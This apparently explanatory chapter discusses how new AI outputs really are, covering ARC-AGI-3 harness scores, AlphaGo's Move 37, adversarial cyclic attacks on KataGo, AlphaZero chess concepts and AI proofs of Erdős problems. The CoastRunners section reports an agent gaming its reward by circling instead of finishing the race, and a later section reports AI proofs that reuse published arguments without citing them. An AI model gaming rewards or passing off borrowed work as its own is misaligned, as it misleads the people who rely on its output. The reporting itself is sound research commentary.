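The results for GPT-6 Astra depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. A fair comparison uses the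 standard harness for both models, and the improvement is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

With the second harness, Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96.0% of the levels. Playing this efficiently would be hard by blind trial and error, or with a badly wrong idea of how the game works. Astra's notes also listed objects, positions and planned sequences of moves in a compact code, but these are stated rules, like the ones o3 wrote, and call for the same caution. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because every game has fixed mechanics and a definite goal.

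The model was the same in both harnesses, so at least some of its failures in the standard harness came from limits on what it could retain between moves. A model can score low even when it is able to find the rule, as o3 did when it misread pictures of grids.

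## Go programs that play original moves and lose to simple traps

The rules of the board game Go set a goal but no method for choosing moves, so a program can use any method that wins. Researchers therefore can't compare its method with an intended one, as they can with an abstract puzzle, and have to judge the program by the opponents and positions it can handle.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. No computer can check all possible continuations, so a strong program has to judge unfinished positions.

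### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo, developed by Google's DeepMind, combined a search with policy networks, which propose moves, and value networks, which estimate who will win from a given position (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). It learned first from the games of human experts and then from games against itself.

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. On each pass it follows promising moves from the current position to the edge of the tree and evaluates a new position there. It then updates the average value of every move along the way. To decide which move to follow, it picks the one with the highest total of

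Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability that the policy network gives it. N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of those passes that took this move, and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well, while the rest of the formula favours moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried.

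Suppose a position allows only two moves, c is 1, and an untried move is valued at 0.50, an even chance. Move A has a P of 0.9999 and an average value of 0.50. Move B has a P of 0.0001 but leads to positions worth 0.55. At first every pass goes to A. But A's bonus shrinks as the passes add up, while B's grows, and after about 10,000 passes the search tries B. It then finds B's higher value and sends nearly all later passes there. The program plays the move it has tried most, which becomes B after about 20,000 passes.

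### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The most famous moment was its 37th move in the second game. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a report that AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play near a single white stone elsewhere. The commentators could not tell whether the move was good. Some observers thought it must be a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*.

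The new stone was on the fifth line from the edge. Envisioning's *Move 37* explains that playing there went against long tradition at that stage of a game. A stone on the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, and players generally thought this gave away too much.

AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move, according to a quotation published by Google Arts & Culture. About 325 points were still free, so someone playing at random would have chosen it roughly 30 times as often, which means the network had learned that people avoid such moves. The estimate is good evidence that AlphaGo was not copying an expert, but it is not a count of human games and does not rule out that someone had played a similar move before.

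The search could still favour the move because the positions that followed it had high values. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned those values by playing against itself. Training involves many random choices, so a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have explored such moves.

The forum post *What was so great about Move 37?* observes that people now use "Move 37" as shorthand for a creative and effective idea that no human would consider. AlphaGo won that game, but one win does not show how much the move contributed. Lee won the fourth game of the same match after his 78th move exposed a serious weakness in AlphaGo. In June of that year, a member of the DeepMind team said they had fixed the problem.

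### What players learned from the programs

If an idea also works for other players, it is less likely to be a quirk of one game. By 2017, professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's openings in tournaments. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) gives the example of the three-three invasion, in which a player plays inside a corner where the opponent already has a stone. The invasion had not yet brought professionals consistent wins, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow it up.

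In *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse tells Frank Lantz that the lasting lesson was more general. Players used to learn joseki, which are worked-out opening sequences, and usually played them to the end. Strong programs mix these sequences and often break one off to play elsewhere. Players learned from this that they can leave any local exchange early if the rest of the board justifies it. They can apply this principle in positions that no program has shown them.

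A Go proverb sensibly warns against crawling along the second line, because each stone gains little territory at the edge while the opponent builds a wall facing the centre. AlphaGo repeatedly ignored this advice, and its games showed that crawling can be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. Such a proverb is itself a partial rule that works in most positions and fails in some.

Memorised sequences are still useful. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, won two of three games against KataGo, a later program far stronger than AlphaGo's human opponents. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. In the second game he got through a very complicated joseki because he had memorised the answers while studying with KataGo. Morse thinks that Shin was better at calculating sequences of moves, and that KataGo was much better at judging whole positions.

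### The cyclic attack

KataGo's judgement has a large gap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. The program could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacker started with random parameters and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game to the strongest version and learned little, so the researchers started with an early, weaker version and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. They then gradually let KataGo search more.

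Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The new attacker learned a different strategy, which became known as the cyclic attack. The table shows its results against KataGo without the hand-written rule.

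| Search passes by KataGo per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search passes per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence because ten million passes take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

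The attacker beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, not by being a stronger Go player. It loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo.

The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo misjudges whether a group is in danger when its stones form a closed loop. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

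Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left it open. A few channels in one late layer of the network responded very differently to the two. This helps locate the problem but does not explain the faulty calculation. The network may add up a group's free points by passing information from stone to stone, which would work on ordinary groups but could count the same points twice around a loop. The experiment did not test this explanation.

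One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other programs. KataGo's failure therefore does not depend on one exact sequence of moves.

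### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. A retrained attacker also won 56% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even when that network made 65,536 search passes per move.

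Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo seems to play as if it could recapture one stone, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. The attacking program won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, although it did worse when KataGo searched more.

The researchers then tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker learned to beat the latest KataGo. The resulting program defeated nearly all the attackers it had trained against. But the final attacker won 42% of its games even when the program used 65,536 passes per move, and a separately trained attacker won 81% when the program used 512. Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

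These attackers still used rings but changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players find all the variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo learned to deal with the rings it had seen without learning a general rule about rings, much as Lake and Baroni's networks needed dozens of examples before they could combine "jump" with other words.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the flaw by training a vision transformer to play at a professional level. The transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so convolution is not necessary for the flaw. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays against an opponent with the same blind spots. That would explain why the flaw is so widespread, but they did not test another way of training.

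The three defences in the 2024 study made attacks harder, and attacks won less often against programs that searched a lot, but none removed the weakness. Later defences may have done better. KataGo's users still collect positions that it misreads so that its developers can train it on them.

### Whether the flaw discredits the original moves

A sceptic could argue that these programs don't understand what makes a group safe, which is one of the first things a beginner learns. If they judge something so basic by a shortcut, then an admired opening move might also depend on a cue that happened to work in practice games. The same network evaluates both kinds of position, and its confidence is not a reliable guide, because it was above 99% in games it was about to lose.

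This argument is strong against the claim that the programs have mastered Go as a whole, but much weaker against any particular original move. Move 37 came in an ordinary game with no ring on the board, and a mistake about rings affects a calculation only if rings are likely to appear in it. Rings are rare in normal play, which is probably why KataGo never learned to handle them. The general lesson about leaving exchanges early has also held up in games between people, who have no network to evaluate their positions.

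The evidence is also indirect, because Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, not the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. Their attack has worked against several similar programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. An earlier group trained an attacker that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, when the copy used a moderate amount of search. AlphaGo very likely had similar weaknesses, but nobody can infer from KataGo's games which rule produced move 37.

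Both claims can be true because a program's rule may be broad within one range of positions and fail outside it. In the two-by-two table of new outputs and broad rules, AlphaGo belongs in the "broad" column if the range covers only positions that strong players reach. If the range covers every position an opponent could legally create, KataGo clearly doesn't belong there, and AlphaGo probably doesn't either. The partial rules for addition were limited in the same way, since they failed on longer numbers.

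A single game can't show how widely the idea behind a move applies. Researchers would need to find the idea inside the network and test it in other positions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network had developed representations of many human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

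The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step, using as few of the network's internal values as possible. Suppose three such values are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line, and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. Only the second value is higher in the preferred line, so a direction based on that value would be a candidate.

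Many candidates found this way could be meaningless, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Usefulness.** They collected positions that illustrated the concept and used them to train another chess network that did not know it. They kept the concept if this network then improved faster at such positions. A random direction should give no improvement.
- **Novelty.** They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and compared the range of internal activity that each set produced. They kept a concept if it contained information found only in the range for AlphaZero's games.

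In one example, White has strong pieces near a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve chess positions like this one. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts and tried more positions. Schut and colleagues report that all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples, but they call the study small and preliminary.

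The improvement suggests that at least some of AlphaZero's unusual moves follow patterns that carry over to other positions. However, the study had only four players, and practice with this kind of exercise might explain part of their improvement. The test also counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, so it would not reveal an error that AlphaZero makes consistently. The novelty filter could let through ideas that some players already know, because those ideas can be missing from a sample of grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, which fits Boden's description of combinational creativity.

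However, a new idea can be teachable, effective and repeatable but still be a shortcut that does not apply broadly. A Go expert learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it to beat several programs, but a human amateur would beat the same strategy.

### The boat that never finished

An agent trained to play a boat-racing game found a simpler kind of original shortcut. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the game, CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the route. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it outscored human players by 20%, according to Net Literacy's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2020).

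Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, and a small loop passes three of them. Finishing the race earns 300 points from targets. Eleven laps of the loop earn 330, and the agent can keep circling. A player who cared only about points would also stay in the loop.

Designers often add rewards along the way because an agent that scores only at the finish line may rarely get there by chance, which leaves it little to learn from. DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". To make them so, designers give each state of the game a number, such as the boat's progress along the course, and reward only the change in that number. Moving from 3 to 5 earns 2 points, and going back from 5 to 3 loses them. If future points count as much as present ones, any route that circles back to its starting state earns nothing overall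 from these rewards.

The boat's circling is both original and a shortcut, like the Tetris program's endless pause. The boat's reward favoured circling, so further training on the same reward could only have reinforced it. KataGo's training rewarded the right thing, winning, and its flaw came instead from practice games that contained too few rings of stones.

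## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

A mathematical argument with one flawed step does not prove its conclusion, whereas a Go program can win many games with a flawed idea. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, by hand or with a computer, so they can usually agree on whether an AI system has solved a problem. They disagree more about whether the proof is novel, because a correct proof may contain a new idea or may repeat an argument from the training data in different notation.

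### What a checked proof settles

Many recent AI proofs come in a form that a computer can check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem or that the result is new.

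A mismatch between two statements of a problem is easy to miss. One problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns the density of a set of numbers, and "density" has several definitions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

### From old answers to new methods

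Erdős posed very many problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. They range from famous conjectures to questions nobody had looked at for decades. Bloom says that many of those solved by AI were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

Listing a problem as open means only that nobody involved knows of a solution. Several times, a model has "solved" a problem whose answer was already in print. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) mentions that KoishiChan, a member of the website's forum, had been very successful at finding earlier papers that answered problems AI was claimed to have solved.

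The earlier answer may also lie outside the research literature. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, including number 397. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that this problem was a question on the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof alone does not show whether the model derived the answer itself or memorised it from a competition archive. Either way, the answer was not historically new in Boden's sense.

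Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions with no known precedent from those that people later found in the literature, and also lists lesser contributions, such as literature searches and formal versions of known proofs. Because the wiki lists successes, it does not give a success rate. According to Liu, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open problems in a study of 700. Another agent tried all 353 formal statements then available and resolved nine, but Adamczewski and Bloom count these as only four unambiguously solved problems.

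### Problem 728

The solution to problem 728 had no known precedent, although there were several precedents for its method. The problem is to find how large k = a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × k! and a and b both have to stay well below n. The factorial 5!, for example, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, then k = 2, and a! × b! = 720 divides n! × k! = 1,440.

The AI proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The question then becomes whether one binomial coefficient divides another:

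C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. In the example, C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when someone adds m to itself in base p. Written in binary, 3 + 3 is 11 + 11, which has two carries, so 2 divides 20 twice. In base 5 there is one carry, so 5 divides 20 once.

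The proof therefore requires a number m that produces many carries in many bases at once. Counting the numbers between M and 2M that fail in some base shows that they do not fill the range, so at least one suitable m must be left. This gives infinitely many examples in which the gap k grows in proportion to the logarithm of n.

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the informal argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. The first version answered only one reading of a vaguely worded question. After forum members agreed on the intended reading, the operator asked the model whether it could upgrade the argument, and a proof followed within a day. Sothanaphan says that nobody gave any mathematical hints.

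KoishiChan found no earlier solution this time, but the approach was familiar. Erdős had studied a closely related question in 1968, and in 2015 Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem to show that, for each fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for nearly all m. The AI proof let k grow with m and used a more complicated divisor. When forum members asked Pomerance, he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote a note with very similar results. The right expert could probably have solved the problem quickly if asked.

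The proof of problem 728 turned out to be reusable. AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 within the following week, and people then noticed that modified versions of the 728 proof were enough for both. The method was, however, only a short step from earlier work.

Later in 2026, an amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem, and experts called the method new. An amateur is less likely than a specialist to have put the key idea into the prompt, so the model's contribution is easier to judge. Bloom considers the AI solutions to problems 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183 the most notable, because all three were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers.

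### How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

The grid has more unit distances if a longer distance serves as the unit. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Moving 1 across and 8 up reaches one of them, moving 4 across and 7 up reaches another, and swapping the numbers or reversing either direction gives the rest. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives its n points nearly 8n unit distances.

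| Squared distance | Prime factors | Moves of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 |

Each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of moves. It also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger, and the primes themselves keep growing. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is at least

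n^(1 + c / log log n)

for some constant c. This eventually exceeds 10n, 1,000n and every other fixed multiple of n. But c / log log n shrinks towards zero, so the total eventually falls below n^1.01 and every other fixed power above 1.

Erdős conjectured that, for any ε > 0, the number of unit-distance pairs in any arrangement of n points would stay below n^(1 + ε) once n was large enough. The best proven upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simplified version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

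### From the grid to larger number systems

The disproof uses flat pictures of high-dimensional grids. A simpler case is an ordinary cube with edges of length 1, drawn flat so that every edge keeps its length, which gives 8 points and 12 unit distances. A cube in f dimensions has edges in f directions and 2^f points, each with f neighbours, so ten dimensions give 1,024 points and 5,120 unit distances. Adding dimensions gives more unit distances per point, but the number of directions grows much more slowly than the number of points. To disprove the conjecture, both numbers have to grow exponentially with f.

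Number theory supplies the extra directions. Write the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The prime 5 splits into two factors in this system, (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one by the other gives

(2 + i) / (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) / 5,

which has absolute value 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Primes that split therefore provide unit moves. Erdős in effect kept this number system and used more and more primes.

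The AI proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system by using number fields, which contain the ordinary fractions and the roots of certain polynomials. The fields have degree 2f, and each number in them has f complex values that serve as its coordinates. The proof takes a finite set of numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value below some limit, then plots only the first coordinate of each in the plane. In these fields, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them, so adding such a number moves every coordinate by a distance of exactly 1.

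In the simplified version, one prime such as 101 is enough. It splits into f pairs of factors instead of a single pair. For each pair, there are k + 1 ways to divide k factors between the two partners, or (k + 1)^f combinations altogether. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number, but the combinations fall into a limited number of classes, h. Comparing those in the most common class gives at least

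(k + 1)^f / h

numbers with absolute value 1.

This would be useless if h grew too fast or the fields' whole numbers became too thinly spread, which is usually a danger as the degree rises. But a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides an endless sequence of fields in which the resulting loss per dimension stays below a fixed limit and 101 splits completely in every field. The number of unit moves is then at least B^f, where B is fixed and can be made as large as necessary by choosing k, while the number of points is at most A^f for some larger A.

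Since B^f = (A^f)^(log B / log A), the number of moves is at least a fixed power of the number of points. Some moves lead outside the set, but a large enough k more than makes up for the lost pairs. The total number of pairs is therefore at least n^(1 + ε), for a fixed ε and arbitrarily large n.

The improvement is tiny in practice. In Alon and colleagues' worked example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the factor n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. However, any fixed positive ε is enough to refute the conjecture.

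### What was known and what was new

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature.

| Ingredient | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Treating the grid as a number system | A standard way to read Erdős's construction |
| Comparing combinations of prime factors in the same class | Ellenberg and Venkatesh used a similar step to study number fields |
| Fields of growing degree with a bounded cost per dimension | Golod and Shafarevich; others later used them for codes and sphere packings |
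| Fixed primes and growing degree, applied to distances in the plane | No earlier use known |

Alon and colleagues say that letting the degree grow is a novel ingredient, and that the key novelty is the two lemmas that combine the pieces. Looking for counterexamples in number fields was not entirely new.

Will Sawin explains why the last step was hard to see. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more points in it, but for any fixed field this gives essentially the same bound that Erdős had. Someone who tried a few fields would see no improvement, and so no reason to try a sequence of them.

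Jacob Tsimerman had come close when he briefly looked for a counterexample using varying fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a long time to explore. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

### How much insight it took

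The nine mathematicians give their views in the second half of the paper. Noga Alon calls the solution an outstanding achievement and stresses that many excellent researchers had tried and failed. Arul Shankar considers the proof extremely ingenious and concludes that current models can have original ideas and carry them through. He also notes that most of the model's written reasoning looked for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture.

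Timothy Gowers is more cautious. He misheard the news and spent an evening thinking that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things than finding a proof that needed a major new idea. He does not claim that the model just got lucky.

Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints form a string of k bits and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is about 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k strings. The hint "look for a counterexample" would take one bit, though it deserves extra weight here because it was so unexpected. A later hint would be to let the degree grow while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full list for this proof is fairly short, and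 that Guth and Katz's 2010s solution of a related problem would have needed a much longer one. He calls this wild speculation, and would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

Bloom and Melanie Matchett Wood attribute the discovery partly to where people had directed their attention. Bloom says that to find it, a good mathematician would have had to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe in generalising the grid and know the relevant number theory. The AI met all four conditions. Wood believes that the experts who read the proof would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together and they had spent as long on it. Nobody can test that now, and the experts read the proof knowing that a counterexample existed. Gowers considers that knowledge a valuable hint. Daniel Litt suspects that specialisation has left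 other well-known problems open to short, clever solutions.

They also disagree about what can be learned from the result. Bloom asks whether people now understand discrete geometry better, and answers with a "moderated yes". Number theory is much more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected, but the disproof provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof would probably have required.

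Wood complains that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related work. When a person leaves out such references, colleagues assume they did not know the work, but a model has in some sense read all of it. Victor Wang thinks the model's reasoning indicates it used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and asks whether mathematicians who share their work online mean to offer it to AI companies. The disproof is new, but the evidence does not show how much of it the model worked out itself and how much it took from those papers.

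### Problems with unpublished solutions

Announced successes are weak evidence of how often AI systems solve open problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao listed the gaps in this evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and it is unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

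First Proof, a project run by eleven mathematicians, tests models on problems from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had solved these problems but had never published or posted the proofs, so a model could not have memorised the answers. In the first round, in February 2026, experts judged about five of OpenAI's ten solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

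The organisers ran the second round themselves with four AI systems. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing their source, and assessed novelty, presentation and citations as well as correctness. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

According to *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026), the judges also reported that the systems did better when a problem resembled a published result. In several cases, the systems translated an existing proof into the new setting without citing it, even keeping its terminology and notation line by line, which a human reviewer would have called plagiarism.

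A model thus cannot copy the solution if the answer is secret, but it can still copy a method. Adapting a published proof is normal in mathematics, and recognising that the proof applies can take skill. The missing citations are a separate failure, but they make the contribution harder to judge because readers may credit the model with someone else's steps.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

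Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős measures AI models' success rate on previously unsolved problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved them. A model had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It worked without human help or internet access, but had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

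A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but the researchers did not count that result because the software had calculated Astra's spending using another model's lower prices, and the true cost was $405.

They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It resolved five of the 68 conjectures in at least one attempt. It tried 56 of the others between two and five times each without success. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

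The conjecture that Astra disproved for $405 was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra's proof shows that no fixed fraction works.

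Another solution, to the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. Take a network of n points in which the points have more than k − 2 neighbours on average. The conjecture says that it must contain every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. Put the n points in any order, then pick a later point that is a neighbour of the first. If the network has m links, there are 2m × (n − 1)! ways to do this. The proof shows step by step that a network without the tree would allow at most (k − 2) × n! ways. Dividing both by n! gives

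2m / n ≤ k − 2.

But 2m / n is the average number of neighbours, which was more than k − 2, so the graph must contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts and proved problem 126 in all four. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments for each. If the model had been reproducing one memorised proof, it would probably have given the same argument every time. The two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture, however, were essentially the same. The researchers caution that solutions to open problems often recombine existing techniques and that experts will need time to compare these proofs with earlier work. The comparison will be especially hard for problem 571, which has a large literature and, in Bloom's view, the most difficult of the five proofs.

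### Why software cannot yet certify novelty

Lean can check a long proof automatically, but no comparable program can check whether a result is new. Porto built a system to attempt this. It translates a paper's statements into Lean, searches for them in Lean's library and in two indexes that together hold more than 17 million entries, and tests whether automatic tools can prove them immediately. Porto tried it on papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results duplicated earlier work, and met obstacles that would affect other systems too.

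One obstacle is translation, because a Lean version can pass every check and still differ in meaning from the statement in the paper. Another is coverage, because the results that the withdrawn papers had duplicated tended to be older than online preprints and were missing from the indexes. A better way of comparing statements would not have found them. A question from a 2012 competition, such as problem 397, could also be missing from an index of research papers and textbooks. A third obstacle affects the tests, because the preprint server removes a paper's source files when the authors withdraw it.

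Even a successful search can wrongly flag a paper as copied. To prevent this, the software has to ignore the paper itself, which is often in the index, and anything published later.

The system can also compare proofs, although Porto's tests on real papers did not use this feature. It lists the earlier results that each proof uses and calculates the share of the combined list that appears in both. If one proof uses results A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, they share two out of four, or 0.5. A low score might suggest a new argument, but it may reflect only a different style.

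In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The average overlap between a model's proof and the traditional one was about 0.37, compared with about 0.68 between runs of Claude Opus 4.6. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared with 13% in the traditional proofs. The propositions are all more than two thousand years old, so the low overlap does not indicate a new result. As with n-gram novelty in stories, an unusual combination does not necessarily express a new idea.

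### The Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof of blow-up together with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. By Liu's account, it covers a fluid with an outside force acting on it, so it does not settle the question for a fluid without one. That alone does not rule out the prize, because the official problem statement allows a smooth outside force in a proof of blow-up. Researchers disputed who deserved the credit and whether the formal statement matched the mathematical one.

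Liu also reports that on 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a claimed proof of blow-up without an outside force, produced with heavy AI assistance. When Liu wrote, nobody had independently checked the proof and its numerical part was not public, so the result was not yet established.

Independent checks matter because AI proofs still contain errors. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified, from about 4,000 attempted problems. Within days, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu and other researchers then ran their own checking program on eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held.

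### The enzyme dispute

A dispute over credit arose in biology after Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times, in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?", reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If those findings were unpublished, a literature search would have missed them, and the discovery would have looked new. Boden raised the same doubt about the girl whose key ideas an adult had just mentioned. But the group's statement alone does not show that its findings influenced the result. Information from one conversation reaches another user's session only if it enters the model's training data or someone supplies it again.

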